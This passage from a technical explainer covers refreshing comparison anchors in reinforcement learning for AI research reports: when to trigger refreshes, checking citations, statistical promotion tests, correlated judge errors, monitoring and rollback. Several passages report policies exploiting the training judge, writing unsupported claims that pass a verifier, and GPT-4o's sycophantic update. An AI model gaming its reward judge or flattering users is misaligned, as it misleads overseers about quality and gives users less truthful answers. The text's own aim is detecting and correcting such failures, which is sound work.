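A fixed schedule is the simplest option, but it replaces some anchors that still work and keeps others too long. Promoting an output to anchor after a single win, as Lei and colleagues did, adapts to each prompt but also responds to lucky wins. Another option is to wait until a large share of groups is saturated.

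Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, used this kind of trigger to decide when to improve rubrics. One 8-billion-parameter Qwen model alternates between answering prompts and learning to write rubrics, while a smaller frozen model judges. At each policy step it writes eight answers to each of 64 prompts. A group counts as saturated if its rewards have a high mean and a standard deviation of at most 0.06. The system then smooths the share of saturated groups:

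smoothed share = α × current share + (1 − α) × previous smoothed share

When the smoothed share reaches 40%, training switches to the rubric phase. Smoothing prevents one unusual batch from causing a switch. If α were 0.1 and the share jumped from 20% to 50% and stayed there, the switch would happen after 11 steps. Training switches back when the average rubric reward over five steps is no more than 0.005 above the average over the previous five. Both thresholds adjust during training to keep the two phases near 25 and 12 steps.

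A second test determines why the rewards are so similar. If the answers barely differ in wording or meaning, the system skips the group. If they do differ, the system treats the rubric as the cause and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for rubric training. The same distinction applies to anchors, because a new anchor can't create differences between eight nearly identical reports.

The table shows what happened when Chen and colleagues changed parts of the method. The last column measures how well the rubrics help a judge pick the better answer.

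| Version | Average on eight benchmarks | RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| Thresholds fixed at their initial values | 72.1 | 47.1 |
| Random phase lengths | 71.4 | 45.3 |
| Fixed alternation | 71.3 | 44.3 |
| Policy also trains on uninformative groups | 70.8 | 48.7 |

The trigger beat fixed alternation by 1.7 points. But when Chen and colleagues changed its target phase lengths from 25 and 12 steps to 10 and 5, the average score fell to 71.4, about the same as fixed alternation. A poorly tuned trigger may be no better than a schedule, and a better-tuned schedule might have matched the original trigger. The benchmarks tested single answers in mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, so the thresholds may not suit research reports.

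In *A-RSI*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a trigger for replacing practice problems about images. After every window of 100 updates, their system counted the problems on which the policy's answers received different rewards. It replaced all the problems if that count fell below 85% of its value two windows earlier, or if accuracy rose by ten points. After six windows, the model scored 60.40 on eleven benchmarks, compared with 58.35 for a model that kept the original problems.

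The evidence on timing is weaker. After eight windows, the trigger scored 61.05 with 800 new problems, and replacement after every window scored 60.64 with 3,200, but the two runs also selected problems differently. With the same selection method, the trigger scored 59.59 and a refresh every two windows scored 59.89. Each result comes from one run, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the trigger times refreshes better than a fixed schedule.

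For research reports, the main reason to use a trigger is to avoid creating unnecessary anchors, since each one takes a research session. Under a win/loss reward, the developer can count sweeps, meaning groups in which all eight rollouts beat the anchor. If every prompt had the same win probability, sweeps in 40% of groups would imply a win probability of about 89%. Groups in which all eight rollouts lose need a weaker anchor, so the developer should count them separately from sweeps.

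A sweep is also better evidence than a single win that a prompt's anchor is too easy, since even a policy with a 70% chance of winning each comparison sweeps only 6% of the time. A reasonable rule would be to consider a refresh when the smoothed share of sweeps reaches a threshold, then replace anchors only for the prompts with sweeps.

### Check the claims before the style

A new anchor affects the reward of every rollout the judge compares with it, so one error in it can distort many rewards. Checking anchors is manageable because there are far fewer of them than rollouts. Xie and colleagues used 269 open-ended tasks, so verifying 50 claims per anchor would take 13,450 checks per full refresh.

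The citation check in *CompareDR* is a useful example to follow. The verifier receives one claim and passages from the cited source, and decides whether the source supports the whole claim, supports only part of it, contradicts it or provides too little material to tell. A page that fails to load doesn't count as a contradiction. A separate verdict on whether the claim is true can draw on other sources. If a report gives the correct figure of $92 billion in premiums but cites the wrong page, the developer can correct the citation and keep the figure.

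A citation check needs to confirm that the source supports the claim, as well as that it exists. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 real citations that three models gave in answers to biomedical research questions. It found that 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on research questions and found that they had more trouble with factual accuracy than with providing working links or relevant pages.

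The result also depends on the verifier. In OpenBioRQ, a second judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) deals with this by calibrating the verifier on human labels so that it catches a chosen share of unsupported citations. For example, a developer could collect 99 citations that people marked as unsupported, sort them by the verifier's support score, and flag every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th-lowest of them. This would catch at least 90% of unsupported citations on average.

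That guarantee holds only if new citations resemble the labelled ones. Training can make them differ, because the policy may learn to write unsupported claims that look better to the verifier. The developer would therefore need new human labels for citations from recent reports at each refresh.

*Wyvern* (2026), a system for writing reports with images, uses two measures that could also serve for admission and monitoring. Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited sources support. Citation precision falls when a report includes citations that don't help support its claims. If cited sources support 45 of 50 claims, recall is 90%. Adding dozens of irrelevant links lowers precision but doesn't change recall.

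A cautious rule would reject or correct any new anchor with a contradicted central claim, and would require it to have at least as much source support as the old one. Neither check detects omissions, so someone also has to search for missing material, such as a lawsuit against one of the insurers. The developer can edit anchors freely because the policy doesn't imitate them.

### Compare the new source of anchors with the old one

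Anchors differ from prompt to prompt, so the comparison should test the model that writes them. The old and new sources each write reports on 100 prompts outside the training set, and a judge not used in training compares each pair in both orders. Suppose the new source wins 62 comparisons and loses 38. Against an even contest,

z = (0.62 − 0.50) / √(0.25 / 100) = 2.4

If the judge had no overall preference, a result this uneven in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. The 95% interval for the true win rate is roughly 52% to 71%.

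Game-playing systems have long used similar promotion tests. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced the KataGo program, a new network replaces the current one if it wins at least 100 of 200 games. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) requires the new network to win 55% of 400 games and otherwise keeps the old one. The table gives the chance of passing each of these tests and a third that requires 60 wins in 100 games.

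| Test | True win rate 50% | True win rate 55% | True win rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wins in 200 | 53% | 93% | Over 99% |
| 220 wins in 400 | 3% | 52% | 98% |
| 60 wins in 100 | 3% | 18% | 54% |

KataGo's test mainly blocks networks that have become worse. For reports, a stricter test is probably better because a new anchor can also introduce new errors. But with only 100 prompts, a strict test rejects many real improvements. A failed test is therefore a reason to keep the old anchor for now, but it doesn't prove that the new one is worse.

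In *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019), a contest between the old and new players stops as soon as the 95% confidence interval for the new player's win rate lies entirely above or below 50%. If the interval narrows to less than ten percentage points without a decision, the old player stays. This saves games when one player is clearly stronger, but repeated checking makes a false promotion more likely than the nominal 95% suggests. A developer using this method for expensive reports should set the checking points and adjust the threshold in advance.

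### A significant result can reflect a shared bias

Random judge errors pull the win rate towards 50%. If a judge is right 82% of the time and picks the new report in 62% of comparisons, the new report is better on about 69% of prompts. Such errors make the test miss improvements, but they don't create a preference for the new anchors.

A consistent bias in the judge can produce a statistically significant result even when the new reports are no better. Suppose the old and new reports are equally good, but the judge prefers the new ones 62% of the time because they are more polished. The expected z is 2.4 with 100 prompts and 7.6 with 1,000. A larger test makes the judge's preference more certain without showing whether it is justified. If the training judge and the outside judge both favor polish, the outside judge will approve the change that the test should have caught.

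More judges help less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of chat answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The effective number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same problem in tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Nine models from seven families provided the equivalent of 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but they would almost always have been right if their errors had been independent.

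Treating judges' votes as independent can also make a chance result look significant. If three judges compare the same 100 pairs and 58% of their 300 votes favour the new reports, a calculation that assumes independence gives z = 2.8. If the correlation between their votes is 0.56, the correct value is about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Hossain and colleagues found that up to 28% of simulated 100-pair tests were significant only when they treated the votes as independent. Counting each prompt as one observation corrects this, but it doesn't remove a preference that all the judges share.

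Mixing different kinds of judges may help. Adding five small open models to six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of the three best frontier models was still slightly more accurate (93.3%) than that of all eleven models (91.5%).

Expert comparisons are a better test of shared bias, though experts have preferences too. A developer would need about 135 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 62% preference. A smaller sample can reveal obvious problems, but a result near 50% would be inconclusive.

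### How well do judges compare research reports?

*DeepResearch RewardBench* provides direct evidence on research reports. It contains 331 comparisons, of which 160 are between two reports, 138 between three and 33 between four. The table gives results for four of the 19 models tested.

| Judge | Better of two | Best of three | Full ranking of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.87% | 60.14% | 33.33% |
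| Kimi K2 | 87.50% | 79.71% | 39.39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.87% | 91.30% | 31.25% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 81.25% | 84.78% | 60.61% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33.3% | 4.2% |

No model ranked four reports correctly more than 60.61% of the time. Changing the order of reports moved ranking accuracy by up to seven percentage points. GPT-4.1 was the best at choosing between two reports but among the weaker of these judges with three or four. A developer who builds a ranked set of anchors should therefore test the judge on the format it will use, and probably build the ranking from pairs.

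These accuracies probably overstate how well the judges would do in an admission test, because agreeing with the labels partly means agreeing with a language model. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the RACE scores behind many of the labels, and o3-mini applied expert-written rubrics to produce the rest. GPT-4.1 also helped score some of the rubric-based examples at an early stage.

Three annotators, who each had or were studying for a doctorate, checked the labels. Their agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after discussion. The researchers discarded cases in which the human judgments completely contradicted the AI scores or the annotators couldn't reach a consensus. This makes the labels more reliable but removes some of the cases most likely to expose a bias shared by language models. The reports in each comparison differ in length by no more than 10%, so a judge that favours longer reports could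 still be highly accurate.

In 63.5% of the 52 judging failures that the researchers examined by hand, the judge used criteria that were not in the rubric. One judge preferred a report without any references because its figures were specific, although it noted that the report's citations might not be real. Two other judges dismissed a Chinese film's true box-office figure as invented because they lacked information about the recent record and misread the unit. A newer anchor is more likely to contain facts that postdate the judge's training, and a judge without search may reject the anchor because of those facts.

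### Keep the original anchors and watch several measures

After a refresh, the developer should keep the original anchors as a fixed test set on held-out prompts, and should also keep the judge and its instructions fixed. If the judge has to change, the new judge should rescore some earlier reports so that the developer can separate its effect from changes in the policy. Once the policy beats nearly all the original anchors, its win rate against them can't rise much further, but it can still reveal a decline.

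*ShuttleArena* (2026), a simulated badminton system, displays such results in a table with policy versions as rows and fixed old opponents as columns. Each cell gives a win rate over 200 rallies, with a margin of error of about seven points when the rate is near 50%. With 100 research prompts, the margin would be about ten points. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) also checks progress every 20 minutes against an outside opponent, the Stockfish chess engine.

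ShuttleArena also offers some support for keeping old opponents in training. Training against only the latest opponents stopped producing clear gains after about 3 million steps. When the researchers added older opponents, improvement continued until 5 to 6 million steps. For reports, the equivalent would be averaging a rollout's verdicts against an old and a new anchor. The right mix is unknown, and the result may not transfer to reports because badminton has a winner that doesn't depend on a judge.

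Scores from a judge not used in training can reveal a decline that the training judge's scores don't show. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers to a separate benchmark. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

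A constant bias in either judge can't explain these opposite movements. A judge that always scores answers five points too high shifts its curve up without changing the curve's shape. A bias that changes as the answers change could still explain them. If the two judges shared a bias, their scores could also both rise while quality falls.

At least one outside judge should compare reports without seeing the training criteria, because judges who use those criteria can miss declines in quality. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that judges using the training rubric preferred the trained model, even when a strong judge had guided training, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's responses were more complete but less factually correct and less concise.

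Frequent checks needn't add many research sessions. If training uses 32 prompts per step and eight reports per prompt, as in DR Tulu, 20 steps take 5,120 sessions. Testing 100 held-out prompts every 20 steps would add 100 more, or about 2%. Source checks and a stronger judge cost extra. Expert review can be less frequent.

| Warning pattern | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate rises against new anchors but falls against the original ones | The policy is losing strengths that the new anchors also lack | Restore the previous anchors and policy |
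| Both win rates rise, but source support falls | The judge rewards unsupported content | Restore both, then correct the judge or reward |
| The training judge's score rises while the outside judge's falls | The policy is exploiting the training judge | Return to the policy with the best outside score |
| Both win rates and length rise, but experts see no improvement | The judges may share a preference for length | Pause refreshes and compare reports of similar length |
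| Nearly every rollout loses after a refresh | The new anchors are too strong | Restore the previous anchors on those prompts |
| Win rate stays near 50%, and repeated judgments often disagree | The reports may be about equally good | Don't refresh until the rollouts vary more |

### When to restore the previous anchors

Before every refresh, the developer should save the anchors, policy weights, judge version and judge instructions together. Restoring an anchor changes future rewards, but it doesn't remove what the policy has already learned. Replacing the new anchors is enough if they are only too strong, but if source support or expert preference has fallen, the developer should also restore the saved policy weights.

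A single poor measurement can be due to chance. On 100 prompts, a fall from 90% to 80% against the original anchors gives z = 2.0, and a developer who checks several measures every 20 steps will see some falls of that size by chance. A sensible rule is to pause as soon as a serious warning appears, repeat the test on other prompts, and restore the previous version if the decline persists. If an anchor contains a confirmed false claim, the developer should correct or remove it immediately, without a statistical test.

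Changes in source support need particular care because claims from the same report are often supported or unsupported together. Suppose support falls from 92% to 88% between two sets of 50 reports, with 20 claims per report. The z-score for the drop would be 3.0 if all 1,000 claims in each set were independent, but only 1.8 if claims in the same report had a correlation of 0.1. Checking more reports would therefore help more than checking more claims in each report.

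Liu and colleagues rolled back any training window that failed their health checks. The system discarded the window's weights and retried once from the last accepted version, with the same problems and random seed. A second failure stopped the run. Retrying a failed refresh with the same anchors makes sense only if the problem was technical. If the anchors or judge caused the failure, the developer should change them before trying again.

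Automated measures shouldn't override expert judgement by default. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* acknowledges that offline evaluations and user tests had generally looked good before release. Willison (2025) quotes a passage saying that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and considers ignoring them the biggest mistake. OpenAI first changed the model's instructions as a temporary measure, then restored the previous version. Although this case involved a chat model update, the same conflict can arise in an anchor refresh when experts dislike reports that every judge prefers.
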